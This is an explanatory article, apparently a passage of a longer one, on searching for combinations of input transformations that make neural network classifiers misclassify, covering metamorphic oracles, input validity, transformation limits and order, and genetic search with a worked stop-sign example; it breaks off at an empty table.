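# Searching for Input Transformations That Make a Neural Network Misclassify, and Judging Which Failures Matter

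## What the search looks for and what counts as a failure

Neural networks that classify inputs can give wrong answers after changes that a person would barely notice, such as a slight tilt, a darker exposure, or a renamed variable in source code. To find such cases automatically, testers take an input that the network classifies correctly, use a search algorithm to combine small changes to it, and keep the combinations that make the answer wrong. Researchers in software engineering and computer security have built tools for this, mostly for images, and the tools nearly always find some wrong answers. Judging which ones matter is harder, because the changed input may no longer be a fair test, and a wrong answer on a fair test may be tolerable in one application and dangerous in another.

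### The classifier and the search

A classifier takes an input $x$ and returns a score $f_c(x)$ for each class $c$ on a fixed list. In most image classifiers, the scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. A network isn't necessarily right nine times in ten when its highest score is 0.9, even though the scores look like probabilities.

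Suppose a network that classifies traffic signs correctly labels a photograph of a stop sign, giving "stop" a score of 0.94 (the figures are invented). The search starts from this photograph, called the seed input, whose correct label is known. A tester rotates it by 4 degrees, and the score for "stop" drops to 0.88. The tester then darkens the rotated picture by subtracting the same amount from every pixel, which lowers the score to 0.67. Finally, a slight blur, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood, lowers "stop" to 0.41 and raises "speed limit" to 0.46. The network's answer is now wrong, though anyone looking at the picture would still see a stop sign.

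Each of these steps is a transformation, a change to an input with a parameter such as the angle of rotation. The ordered list of steps with their parameter values is a transformation sequence. The new picture is $x' = t_3(t_2(t_1(x)))$, where $t_1$ rotates, $t_2$ darkens and $t_3$ blurs. A limit restricts how large a parameter, or the total change, can be. Within the limits, the search varies the transformations, their parameters and their order to raise or lower one number, the objective (also known as the fitness function). Here the obvious objective is the score for "stop", which the search tries to lower. The answer was still right after the first two steps, so a tester who recorded only the answers would have seen no progress. A search can do better than guessing because it tracks the falling score.

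Software engineers used optimisers to generate tests for ordinary programs before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. Phil McMinn surveyed this field, called search-based software testing, in 2004; its methods include genetic algorithms. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image could make a network misclassify it, and a large literature on attacks followed. Two tools from 2017 applied test generation from software engineering to neural networks. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) starts from seed inputs and follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input alters the scores fastest, until several networks built for the same task disagree. Pei, Cao and colleagues ran it on fifteen networks, from digit readers to malware detectors. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tests networks that steer cars.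 It applies rotation, blur, brightness changes, rain, fog and other effects to road photographs, and uses a greedy search to combine them. Both tools also try to raise neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests have activated. This measure is modelled on code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests have run.

### The oracle problem and metamorphic relations

To call a network's answer wrong, a tester needs a right answer to compare it with. Software testers call a source of right answers a test oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem. A person labeled the original stop-sign photograph, but nobody has labeled the rotated, darkened and blurred version. A search can generate new inputs quickly; DeepXplore produced, on average, one error-exposing input per second on a laptop.

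*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) deals with ordinary programs whose outputs are hard to check. One example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a graph. If the graph is large and the program returns a distance of 34, checking that answer by hand is impractical. But the tester can run the program again with the two points swapped. If every connection runs both ways, the two distances should be equal, so different answers prove that at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows the true distance. A rule like this, about how the outputs before and after a change to the input should relate, is called a metamorphic relation.

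For classifiers the relation is usually the simplest one possible, namely that the answer should stay the same:

$$\arg\max_c f_c(t(x)) = \arg\max_c f_c(x)$$

The tester uses the seed input's label as the correct label for the new picture. This works only if the change was label-preserving, meaning that the seed input's label is still correct afterwards. Unlike the symmetry of distances in a graph, which is a theorem, the claim that a stop sign is still a stop sign after 4 degrees of tilt and some blur is a judgement about signs and human eyesight, and it holds only for some parameter values. Every later result of the search depends on this assumption, because if the correct label did change, the network may have been right and the tester wrong.

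The assumption that a transformed input keeps its seed's label can fail badly. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, ran five test generators and asked 220 people to say what the resulting images showed. A classifier had given each image a different label from its seed's. Among the images that people accepted as house numbers, an average of only 38% still showed the original digit. People read one image generated from a 5 as a 1. The share ranged from 9% for two of the tools to 79% for DeepXplore. The two tools at 9% redraw the digit instead of tilting or darkening it, so the 38% average doesn't estimate how often labels survive rotation or blur, but it is a good reason to check. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, still describe reusing the seed's label as the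 usual way around the oracle problem.

How strictly to apply the relation is a choice too, and the number of reported failures depends on it heavily. DeepTest's networks return a steering angle, and a car can safely tolerate small variations in that angle. Tian and colleagues therefore accepted an answer as long as

$$(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \, \mathrm{MSE}_{orig}$$

where $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the human-labelled angle for the seed input, $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle after the transformation, and $\mathrm{MSE}_{orig}$ is the network's mean squared error on the untouched images. The tester sets $\lambda$. At one setting of their other threshold, single transformations produced 23,391 reports of erroneous behaviour with $\lambda = 1$, 330 with $\lambda = 5$ and 3 with $\lambda = 10$. The networks were the same throughout.

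That other threshold dealt with transformations that might change the correct angle, such as a rotation of 30 degrees. For single transformations, Tian and colleagues kept only those under which the network's average error stayed close to its error on the untouched images. But a transformation that makes the network fail across all the images also raises the average error, so the rule would exclude it along with those that change the correct angle. At their chosen settings, Tian and colleagues counted 6,339 erroneous behaviours in total and, checking by hand, judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms. That rate is low, but the tool's builders did the checking themselves, and they describe it as subjective and approximate.

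Whether a rotation is fair also depends on the task. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a search by Engstrom and colleagues that can rotate an image by up to 30 degrees in either direction, for networks that identify the object in a picture. Rotating a photo of a dog doesn't change the correct label, but rotating an image of a road may change the correct steering angle for a network that steers a car.

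DeepXplore instead uses disagreement between networks as its oracle. If two networks answer "stop" and a third answers "speed limit", at least one of them is wrong, and no label is needed to show it. The method needs at least two networks for the same task and, as Pei and colleagues acknowledge, misses any mistake that all of them share. It also assumes that the image has a right answer, but networks can disagree about a meaningless smear as easily as about a sign.

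### Failures and faults

Software testers distinguish failures from faults. *Failure (glossary)* in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, includes a definition of failure as an event in which a system "does not perform a required function within specified limits". The University of Pittsburgh's *Definitions* defines a fault as a software defect that can cause a failure.

A small program in the report by Chen and colleagues illustrates the difference between a failure and a fault. The program looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list, but one line has `mid+2` instead of `mid+1`. It returns the right position for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, but gives wrong results for 18 and 40. Those two results are failures, and the `+2` is the fault that causes them. Changing it to `+1` removes both failures.

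Nothing in the stop-sign network corresponds to that `+2`. The network's answers come from its weights, often millions of numbers adjusted by training. No programmer wrote them, and no specification gives the right value for any one of them. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) gives misconfigured learning parameters and unrepresentative training data as faults that can exist in a system whose code has no bug. Some tools do try to locate faults within the network. DeepFault, one of those that Mzoughi and colleagues compared, ranks neurons by how their activity differs between passing and failing cases. A suspicious neuron may be a useful lead, but there is no known correct version to check it against, as there can be for a line of code.

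"Failure" is also hard to define. Both *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) and *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) point out that a wrong classification does not necessarily indicate a bug, because nobody can guarantee that a trained model will be right every time. One of the digit classifiers in the DeepXplore experiments had an accuracy of 98.96%, or about 104 wrong answers on a test set of 10,000 images, and its testers regarded it as performing well.

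The distinction between failures and faults still applies, but more loosely. A failure is one observed wrong output. A fault is the underlying defect, in the model, its data or its surrounding code, that causes one or more failures, and a tester usually has to infer it from a pattern. The number of failures is therefore a poor guide to the number of faults. Of DeepTest's 6,339 reports, 4,112 came from a single network under artificial fog. Those look more like repeated sightings of one weakness than thousands of separate defects, although the count alone isn't enough to tell.

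A robustness failure is an error that a network makes only because the input was disturbed; it classifies the undisturbed input correctly. The stop sign qualifies because the network got the untouched photograph right. If it had misread that photograph too, the tester would have found an ordinary accuracy problem that didn't depend on the tilt and blur.

A misclassification counts as a failure only if the input is valid. A conventional square-root function can reject a negative number with an error message, but a classifier accepts any array of numbers of the right size, so a network for animals returns an animal even when given a photograph of a car. Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one that a human who knows the domain can confidently give a label from that domain. If the stop sign is darkened until the frame is black, the input is invalid, whatever the network answers. A valid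 input need not be realistic, since a digitally altered dog can look thoroughly unnatural and still be recognisable as an animal.

Besides being valid, the transformed input must keep its original label. If blurring a speed-limit sign makes people confidently read its 30 as an 80, the picture is still a valid input, but 30 is no longer its label. Riccio and Tonella use the term "true misclassification" only for a wrong output on a valid input whose label has stayed the same.

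### Three purposes for the same search

Even a true misclassification can matter more to one tester than to another. In security testing, an attacker chooses the input, so it hardly matters how often that input would turn up by chance, and one success may be enough. The failure matters if the attacker can make the change and still get what they want. In DeepXplore's tests of Android malware detectors, the search could only add entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components, so that the app would not lose functions for lack of permissions. Starting from 2,000 apps, the search found 2,000 inputs on which the detectors disagreed for each of the three networks tested. Malware that passes as harmless after such additions serves its author's purpose, even if the manifest looks odd.

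Safety testing covers conditions that the system will meet in use. For the stop sign, these might be dusk, a loose camera bracket and a dirty lens, and how often they occur together now matters a great deal. Tian and colleagues chose their transformations to imitate such conditions, reasoning that inputs unlikely to appear in the real world may not be very useful even when they expose errors. Riccio and Tonella consider tools that produce barely visible masks of altered pixels more relevant to security than to functional testing, because such masks hardly ever arise outside a malfunctioning camera. One tool can serve both purposes. DeepXplore's permitted changes include a single rectangle that represents an attacker blocking part of the camera and a scatter of tiny black rectangles that represent dirt on the lens.

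For debugging, a failure is useful if it helps someone improve the network, and even an improbable input can do that. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017) notes that the same crafted inputs can fool a model or supply training data at its weak points. When Tian and colleagues retrained one steering network with foggy and rainy pictures added, its mean squared error on other foggy pictures fell from 0.18 to 0.10, and its error on the original images fell slightly, from 0.10 to 0.09. Pei and colleagues used generated inputs to trace a defect they had planted in the training data. They mislabelled 30% of the 9s in a set of handwritten digits as 1s, trained one network on the altered set and another on the clean one, and had DeepXplore generate images that the clean-data network classified as 9 and the other as 1. By looking for the training images most similar to these, they correctly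 identified 95.6% of the mislabelled digits.

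## Choosing the transformations, their limits and their order

Before running a search, the tester has to choose a set of transformations, a range for each one, and a rule for combining them. These choices determine which inputs the search can find. If the range for rotation includes angles at which a handwritten 6 turns into a 9, a search that lowers the score for "6" will probably find those angles and report the rotated images as failures.

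### Families of transformations

In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 56 papers on altering images and sorted the 50 techniques they found into ten categories, ranging from rotation to new images made by a generative model. Tools that search over sequences of transformations tend to use the simpler techniques.

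Changes to pixel values, such as brightness, contrast, colour, noise and blur, leave every object where it was. They are worth testing mainly because cameras produce them anyway. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues point out in *CARBEN* (2022) that adjusting the aperture changes the brightness and putting a filter over the lens changes the colours. Moderate changes of this kind rarely affect what a picture shows, though extreme ones erase it.

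Geometric changes (rotation, shifting, scaling, shearing) move the pixels. They imitate a camera that is tilted or too far away, and the network receives a very different array of numbers while a person sees much the same picture. But they can also change the right answer, as rotation does for a steering network. De Silva and colleagues warn that too much shearing or shifting distorts an image or pushes its key features out of the frame.

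Weather and sensor effects suit safety testing best, because the tester can tie each one to a condition of use. For a traffic-sign network, *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) uses darkening to represent night and shadow, codec errors for faulty video transmission, Gaussian blur for poor focus, and overexposure. There is also some evidence that simulated weather exposes failures while keeping images realistic. When De Silva and colleagues tried their techniques on image-retrieval systems, which return stored pictures resembling a query, simulated weather was one of two techniques that combined the highest failure rates with good realism. But they tested each technique at only one strength and used a multimodal language model to score realism, so the ranking could change at other strengths or with human judges. A drawback of simulated fog is that it combines several effects, so when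 the network fails, the tester doesn't know whether lost contrast or lost detail caused the failure.

For text, the usual transformations are synonyms, typing errors, contractions and changes to punctuation. Typing errors, like dirty lenses, are worth testing because they are common in real use. Text has no equivalent of rotating an image by half a degree. The smallest possible change is one edit, and even that can alter the meaning. While replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" is harmless, replacing "light" with "pale" in a question about light laptops changes what the person is asking.

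When a network reads source code, for example to spot defects, the tester needs edits that preserve the program's behaviour, which can be defined exactly. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) requires that the edited program return the same value or raise the same exception on every possible input, with the same effects on the outside world. Testers can't run every input, so in practice they check that each of the project's own tests has the same outcome as before. The paper's catalogue contains 14 edits. Some are changes a developer might make anyway, such as swapping the two branches of an if-statement, and others are deliberately odd, such as inserting code that never runs.

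Even when a transformation is strictly defined, the tool that applies it can be wrong. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) describes a manual check of 39 code transformations that four earlier publications had presented as behaviour-preserving, 23 of which changed what the program did. A defect detector that changes its answer after one of those 23 edits may well be right to do so.

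### Limits on single transformations

Many testers set ranges by hand, from experience and from looking at examples. DeepEvolution, a search tool for image classifiers, uses ranges tuned this way. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) allows rotation by up to 10 degrees either way, brightness changes of up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and factors between 0.7 and 1.3 for contrast and saturation (the strength of the colours). It allows any change of hue, so red can become green. This does little harm to a picture of a truck, but it is harder to defend for ImageNet, one of the paper's two image collections, which has separate classes for lemons and oranges.

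Another method is to test a few fixed strengths, called severity levels, often numbered 1 to 5, with 0 for no change. For pictures of road scenes, Arif and colleagues set five levels of contrast from a factor of 1.2 to 3.0 and five levels of shift from 20 to 100 pixels. For text, the level is the number of edits in the sentence. Levels make the tests countable and let a user ask about "strong blur with slight darkening". But level 3 of one transformation may be far harsher than level 3 of another, so it can be a mistake to treat equal levels as equally severe. Sometimes the equipment sets the limit. For example, a camera's focal range limits how much zoom can appear in the network's inputs.

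A tester can also cap the total difference between the seed input and the result, instead of limiting the parameters. Two common measures are $L_0$, the number of pixels that differ, and $L_\infty$, the largest difference in any single pixel value. The cap holds however many steps the search takes, but it works badly for geometric changes. Shifting a black-and-white drawing by one pixel may change every pixel along its edges from 0 to 255, although nobody would notice the shift.

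### Why these limits do not bound a sequence

Steps that each stay within their own range can still add up to a large change. Three rotations of 10 degrees make 30, and different transformations accumulate too. With the ranges above, darkening a pixel of value 0.5 by 0.2 brings it to 0.3, and scaling contrast by 0.7 brings it to 0.35, but doing both brings it to $(0.5 - 0.2) \times 0.7 = 0.21$. Adding a blur then removes some of the little detail left in the darkened picture.

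Researchers who alter images to enlarge training sets ran into the same difficulty. *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation* (2017) drops the assumption that every transformation a user supplies preserves the label, and learns which compositions are safe. *Random Field Augmentations for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) multiplies the strength of each transformation by $1/\sqrt{2}$ when it combines two, to keep the pair within the bounds for one. This is exact if the two changes are unrelated, like steps north and east, because two such steps of length $1/\sqrt{2}$ end at distance 1 from the start. If both changes push the same way, the total is $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, 41% over the limit. A tester can similarly divide a range among repeated uses of one transformation.

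Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, gave an early answer for testing. Their tool repeatedly alters images with four pixel-value transformations (contrast, brightness, blur, noise) and four geometric ones (shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation). A sequence may contain only one geometric change, because several in a row are more likely to produce a meaningless picture. The rule for pixel-value changes is that they may repeat as long as the new image meets at least one of two conditions:

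$$L_0 < \alpha N \quad \text{or} \quad L_\infty < 255\,\beta$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixels in the image, and the tester chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1. For example, a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has $N = 784$. With $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.2$, chosen here for illustration, up to 15 pixels may change to any value. If 16 or more change, each must change by less than 51. When an alteration breaks the rule, the tool draws another, up to a fixed number of attempts.

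After a rotation, the new image's pixels no longer line up with the seed's, so comparing them directly would be meaningless. Xie and colleagues therefore compare the new image with a reference image rotated the same way, but their definition and pseudocode differ on what this reference is. In the definition, it is the image just after the geometric step, so any darkening before that step would not count toward the cap. In the pseudocode, it is the original seed with the rotation applied, so earlier darkening still counts. The second version is safer, and anyone reimplementing the rule needs to know which one they have.

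The rule limits a whole sequence of transformations, but its measure is crude, because fifteen pixels at full strength may be enough to close the gap that separates a 3 from an 8. The rule also includes no check that the one geometric change was harmless.

Very cautious limits can also miss failures, as one of DeepHunter's runs shows. The tool keeps an altered image for further alteration only if the image raises a chosen measure of coverage. On ResNet-20, with plain neuron coverage as the measure, altered images soon stopped raising it, so most of the run consisted of single changes to images already in the pool, and the run found no errors. With five other coverage measures, the tool found between 6,100 and 7,900 error-triggering images for the same network, which failed only after several cautious changes in a row. How many of those images were fair tests depends on the rule that limits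 the changes.

### Why order matters

Two transformations commute if applying them in either order gives the same result. Many image transformations don't commute, and the most common reason is clipping. Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, so software changes anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, and later transformations can't recover the original values.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values 0.7 and 0.9. Brightening by 0.2 gives 0.9 and 1.1, and the software clips the 1.1 to 1.0. Reducing contrast by a factor of 0.7 then gives 0.63 and 0.70. In the opposite order, the contrast step gives 0.49 and 0.63, and brightening gives 0.69 and 0.83. Brightening first therefore halves the visible edge, from a difference of 0.14 to 0.07. Even without clipping, each pixel's value would differ by 0.06 between the two orders, because the contrast step also shrinks the added brightness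 when it comes second.

The order of blur and a uniform brightness change normally doesn't matter, because averaging pixels and then adding a constant gives the same result as adding the constant first. But the order can matter when pixel values are clipped to the range from 0 to 1. For example, pixels of 0.1 and 0.9 average 0.5, and adding 0.2 gives 0.7. If we add 0.2 first, the pixels become 0.3 and 1.1, the second is clipped to 1.0, and the average is 0.65.

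Rotating a picture before or after another transformation can change the result. Rotation leaves empty corners, which software often fills with black. These corners turn grey if the tester brightens the picture after rotating it, but stay black if the tester brightens it first. Motion blur smears a picture in one direction, so a sideways blur leaves slanted streaks if the tester then rotates the picture, but level ones if the rotation comes first.

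The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of transformations. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) uses six corruptions, not all of which commute. Six corruptions form 30 ordered pairs, and all six together can be applied in 720 orders, of which the experiments sample 30.

### Searching over the order

Hsiung and colleagues built a search that chooses the order of transformations as well as their strengths. It uses five transformations (hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation) and can add a faint pattern of pixel noise as a sixth. For each transformation, it starts from a random strength and follows the gradient of the network's error for up to ten steps, staying within that transformation's range.

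Order is harder to optimise, because it offers no small steps to follow. With five transformations there are 120 orders and nothing in between. Hsiung and colleagues get around this with a table of weights, in which $z_{ij}$ is the share of transformation $j$ at position $i$ and every row and column adds up to 1. At each position, the program applies all the transformations to the current image and blends the results:

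$$x^{i}_{\text{surr}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} z_{ij} \, A_j(x^{i-1}_{\text{surr}}; \delta_j)$$

where $A_j$ is the transformation and $\delta_j$ its strength. Nobody uses the blended picture as a test. Its purpose is to let the program calculate how the network's error would change if each weight rose a little. The program shifts the weights accordingly, rescales the table so that the rows and columns add up to 1 again, and reads off a definite order. It makes up to five such rounds and stops as soon as the network gives a wrong answer.

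The table below gives the accuracy, in per cent, of normally trained ResNet-50 networks on two image collections. In every row except the first, the program searched for the most damaging transformation strengths.

| Change | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 76.1 |
| Hue | 81.8 | 50.9 |
| Saturation | 94.0 | 72.5 |
| Rotation | 88.1 | 68.2 |
| Brightness | 92.1 | 69.2 |
| Contrast | 93.7 | 71.8 |
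| All five, random order | 59.7 | 31.2 |
| All five, scheduled order | 44.2 | 20.6 |

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, no single change took accuracy below 81%, but all five together cut accuracy by more than half. Choosing the order accounted for 15 percentage points of that loss, and for about 11 points on ImageNet. Adding the pixel noise reduced both networks' accuracy to zero, but the noise alone did the same, so this result is not evidence about the effect of combining changes.

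Order also affected attacks on a network that other researchers had trained to resist pixel noise. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time when a contrast change came before the noise and 49% of the time when it came after. The gap for saturation was only 3 percentage points.

Hsiung and colleagues then trained networks on the composites that their search produced. Accuracy under all five changes in scheduled order rose from 44.2% to 66.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.6% to 38.9% on ImageNet. They report larger gains, of 45 to 60 points on CIFAR-10, but those are measured against networks trained on pixel noise, which do worse than ordinary networks on colour and rotation. Accuracy on untouched images fell from 95.2% to 82.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.1% to 60.0% on ImageNet. Most of that loss was already present in the networks they started from, which had been trained against pixel noise and scored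 87.0% and 62.4%. Whether the gain justifies the loss depends on how often combinations like these will occur in use.

Hsiung and colleagues also built CARBEN, a web page where visitors can reorder the transformations and see how the picture and the network's prediction change. Its leaderboard ranks networks by accuracy under all six changes. For ten leading networks, the ranking under the five ordinary changes had a correlation of only 0.16 with the ranking on a standard test of resistance to pixel noise. Ten networks are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but individual entries show how much the two results can differ. One CIFAR-10 network had 66% accuracy on the standard test but 17% under the five changes. The leading entry, which is the builders' own, had 42% on the standard test and 70% under the five changes. The search over ordinary changes is therefore still needed when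 a network does well on the standard test.

### Counting the combinations

How many tests would it take to try everything? Arif and colleagues work through a case with three transformations (scale, contrast and blur) at six levels each, including level 0 for no change. If order doesn't matter, there are $6^3 = 216$ combinations. One of them changes nothing. In 15, a single transformation is active ($3 \times 5$), in 75 two are ($3 \times 5^2$), and in 125 all three are ($5^3$). If order does matter, each combination of two counts twice and each combination of three counts six times:

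$$1 + 15 + 2! \cdot 75 + 3! \cdot 125 = 916$$

With a fourth transformation, the totals rise to 1,296 and 18,321. Each combination is tested on a whole set of images, and the score $r$ is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. Testing the 216 combinations on 10,000 images already requires 2,160,000 runs of the network.

Some of this work would be unnecessary if the transformations acted independently. Suppose the network is right on 0.9 of the images at one scale setting, on 0.8 at one contrast setting and on 0.7 at one blur setting. Under independence, the expected score for the first two together is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, and for all three it is

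$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.504$$

If the changes act independently, three that look tolerable one at a time would together make the network wrong on half the images. The tester can check for independence by applying the changes in pairs. With 10,000 images, the standard error of a score near 0.72 is about 0.0045, so a measured score of 0.70 where independence predicts 0.72 would be strong evidence against it. Arif and colleagues combine such comparisons over many settings into a chi-squared test.

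However, the product wrongly assumes that the network makes no errors on untouched images. Their object detector for road scenes was right only 82.2% of the time on those images. Two harmless changes would each leave its score at 0.822, yet the product predicts 0.676 for both together. Dividing each score by the accuracy on untouched images before multiplying avoids this.

The figures from Hsiung and colleagues allow a rough check with that correction. If their five changes acted independently, the CIFAR-10 network should have kept about 71% accuracy and the ImageNet network about 37%. The measured values were 59.7% and 31.2% in random order, and lower still in scheduled order. Part of the gap probably arises because their search looks for the worst case, and adjusting five strengths gives it more combinations to try. A tester who multiplies single-change results will overestimate the network's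 accuracy under such a search.

### Predicting the combinations nobody ran

Arif and colleagues' tool, TestifAI, predicts scores without relying on independence. It runs the 91 tests with at most two active transformations, then trains a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on the results to predict the other 125 scores. Its builders compared the predictions with full measurements on five tasks: handwritten digits, small photographs, road scenes, traffic signs, and pairs of questions that may or may not mean the same thing.

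They report an aggregate error of less than 7% for combinations of three and four transformations. More than 90% of the predictions for individual combinations were within 0.1 of the measured score, but that figure includes the tests used to train the forest. The largest error for a whole region was 0.109, in the region where all three transformations were at level 3 or higher. This region contains the harshest combinations, for which a tester would most like to rely on the predictions. Adding a modest number of three-way tests to the training data improved the results.

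Skipping the three-way tests cuts the number of runs by 58%. The tool also stops each test early, once the score has settled over the last few batches of images. Together, these shortcuts save between 60% and 80% of the work for most tasks. Without them, one full set of measurements had taken about 47 hours.

Arif and colleagues used the 216 and 1,296 unordered combinations, so they tested each set of transformations in a single fixed order. The results from Hsiung and colleagues suggest that another order could lower the scores. TestifAI also estimates averages over many images at a few fixed strengths. It can show a tester which region is worth searching, but it doesn't look for the specific image and angle that make the network misclassify.

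Arif and colleagues rely on people who know the application to choose fair combinations of transformations and levels. To help with this choice, they measure how far the changed images are from the untouched ones using a statistical distance called KID, for which lower is better. In one example, two combinations had levels that added up to 10. The one with four active transformations scored 0.043 and still looked valid, while the one with three scored 0.088 and did not. Capping the sum of the levels is therefore a poor way to limit a sequence, since several mild changes can do less damage than a few strong ones. But KID isn't reliable either. For one of the image collections, they show pairs of pictures with equal scores in which only one picture is recognisable.

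### How these choices go wrong

Mistakes at this stage usually leave traces in the failures that the search reports.

If a range is too wide, failures cluster near its limit. Suppose the tester allows 30 degrees of rotation, and 80 out of 100 failures occur above 27 degrees. Some clustering is normal, because larger changes generally do more harm and the search moves towards them. Still, the tester should look at the pictures near the limit and run the search again with a smaller one. If almost all the failures disappear, the original number depended more on the range than on the network. Hue on a full colour wheel has no limit for failures to cluster near, so the tester can only tell whether the colours have changed too much by looking at the pictures.

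A range that is too narrow is easier to overlook because it makes the network look robust. The search finds no misclassifications, and even the strongest permitted changes barely affect the score of the correct class. A tester who sees this should widen the ranges or lengthen the sequences before calling the network robust.

Sometimes one transformation lowers accuracy far more than the others. On ImageNet, changing hue alone reduced the ordinary network's accuracy by 25 points, while each of the other four transformations reduced it by between 4 and 8. A search over all five may then keep finding failures caused by hue. Removing hue and searching again shows whether the others cause failures of their own.

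When sequences are too long, each step looks harmless but the final image is unrecognisable. The signs are that failures cluster in the longest sequences and that an unusually large share of pixels are exactly 0 or 1, which means clipping has removed detail. Replaying a failure one step at a time helps to find the step that made the image unrecognisable.

Testers can also replay a failure with two of its steps swapped. If the network then classifies the input correctly, the failure depends on the order, and a bug report needs to give that order, along with the transformations and their strengths, so that others can reproduce it. A tester who tries only one fixed order won't detect this dependence and may miss failures that another order would expose.

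Finally, the transformation itself may be broken. One reason to suspect this is that failures are as common at the weakest level as at the strongest. For images, the quickest check is to set the strength to zero and confirm that the output is identical to the seed input. For program edits, the tester can run the project's tests before and after the edit, though the edited program can pass them all and still behave differently on an input they don't cover.

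## How a search algorithm builds a sequence, step by step

Once the tester has fixed the transformations and their limits, a program has to choose which sequences to try, because it can rarely try them all. A search algorithm uses the results of earlier tries to pick later ones. Genetic algorithms recombine the best sequences found so far, and swarm algorithms move a group of candidates towards the best points that any of them has reached.

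### The parts of a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm works on a group of candidates, the population, and renews it in rounds called generations. The tester first chooses an encoding, the form in which the program stores each candidate. A list of changes is more useful than the altered picture itself, because the program can lengthen the list, shorten it, mix it with another list and replay it on the seed input. *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2024) uses a list of pixels with their new colours. For a transformation sequence, each entry holds a transformation and its strength, and the entries are listed in the order they are applied.

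The starting population is usually random. A common method is to copy the seed input several times and apply one random transformation to each copy.

As an objective, the score of the correct class, which the search lowered in the first stop-sign example, works but can mislead. If "stop" has fallen to 0.45 and no other class is above 0.10, the network's answer is still safely right, whereas with "speed limit" at 0.47 it is already wrong. A better objective is the margin between the correct class $y$ and its strongest rival:

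$$m(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{c \neq y} f_c(x')$$

The search looks for candidates that lower the margin $m$, and the network's answer becomes wrong exactly when $m$ drops below zero. Bartlett and colleagues use this margin until the answer changes, then switch to the negative of the new top score, so that a candidate that makes the network confidently wrong ranks above one that makes it narrowly wrong.

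Selection decides which candidates become parents. In a tournament, the program draws a few candidates at random and takes the one with the best objective value. A larger tournament favours the best candidates more strongly, which speeds up progress but can soon fill the population with near-copies of one sequence.

Crossover makes a new candidate, the child, from pieces of two parents. Mutation then changes the child slightly by adding a step, removing one or adjusting a step's strength. Crossover can only rearrange steps already in the population, so new steps have to come from mutation.

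The survival step selects which sequences stay for the next generation. Under elitism, the algorithm keeps the best sequences from the parents and children combined, so the best one found so far can't be lost. The search stops when it has used up its budget, when the objective hasn't improved for several generations, or when it has found a failure. Bartlett and colleagues let each search run for another 20 generations after its first success, in case it finds a better candidate.

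### One generation on the stop sign

All the numbers in this example are invented. The network gives the untouched photograph a score of 0.94 for "stop" and 0.04 for the strongest rival, so the margin is 0.90. The tester allows at most 0.20 of darkening in total and starts from four sequences:

| Candidate | Steps in order | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | blur (radius 1), shift 2 pixels right | 0.55 |
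| B | contrast × 0.8, shift 2 pixels left, darken by 0.10 | 0.40 |
| C | shift 3 pixels right | 0.62 |
| D | scale × 0.95, darken by 0.15, blur (radius 1.5) | 0.20 |

The program holds two tournaments of two. It draws A and B for the first, and B wins with 0.40 against A's 0.55. It draws C and D for the second, and D wins. B and D become the parents.

For the crossover, the program cuts both lists after the second step and swaps the ends. One child gets the first two steps of B and the last step of D: contrast × 0.8, shift 2 pixels left, blur with radius 1.5. The other gets scale × 0.95, darken by 0.15 and darken by 0.10. The program discards this second child because it darkens the picture by 0.25 in total, which is over the limit. Each darkening step was within the limit in its parent, so the program has to check the limits again after every crossover.

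Mutation adds a 4-degree rotation to the end of the first child. The program applies the four steps to the original photograph and runs the network on the result, which gives "stop" 0.43 and "speed limit" 0.48. The margin is $-0.05$, so the network misclassifies the transformed photograph.

Elitism keeps the best four of the five remaining candidates (the child, D, B and A) and discards C. If the program were searching for more than one failure, it would now run new tournaments among these four.

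None of the four starting sequences came close to causing a misclassification, and the successful child combined steps from two of them with a new one. But the example makes crossover look better than it often is. Contrast and blur happened to work well together, while two other steps might have cancelled each other out, as a left shift and a right shift do. The program can't predict which steps will combine well, so most children are no better than their parents.

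### Shortening the sequence

Genetic algorithms often build sequences with steps that don't contribute to the failure. Crossover added these steps, and selection didn't remove them because they didn't lower the sequence's fitness score. Removing them makes the transformed image easier to judge and the cause of the failure easier to find.

The simplest method is to leave out one step at a time and run the network again. If the answer is still wrong, the step stays out; otherwise it goes back in. For the invented child, the runs might go like this:

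| Sequence tried | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|
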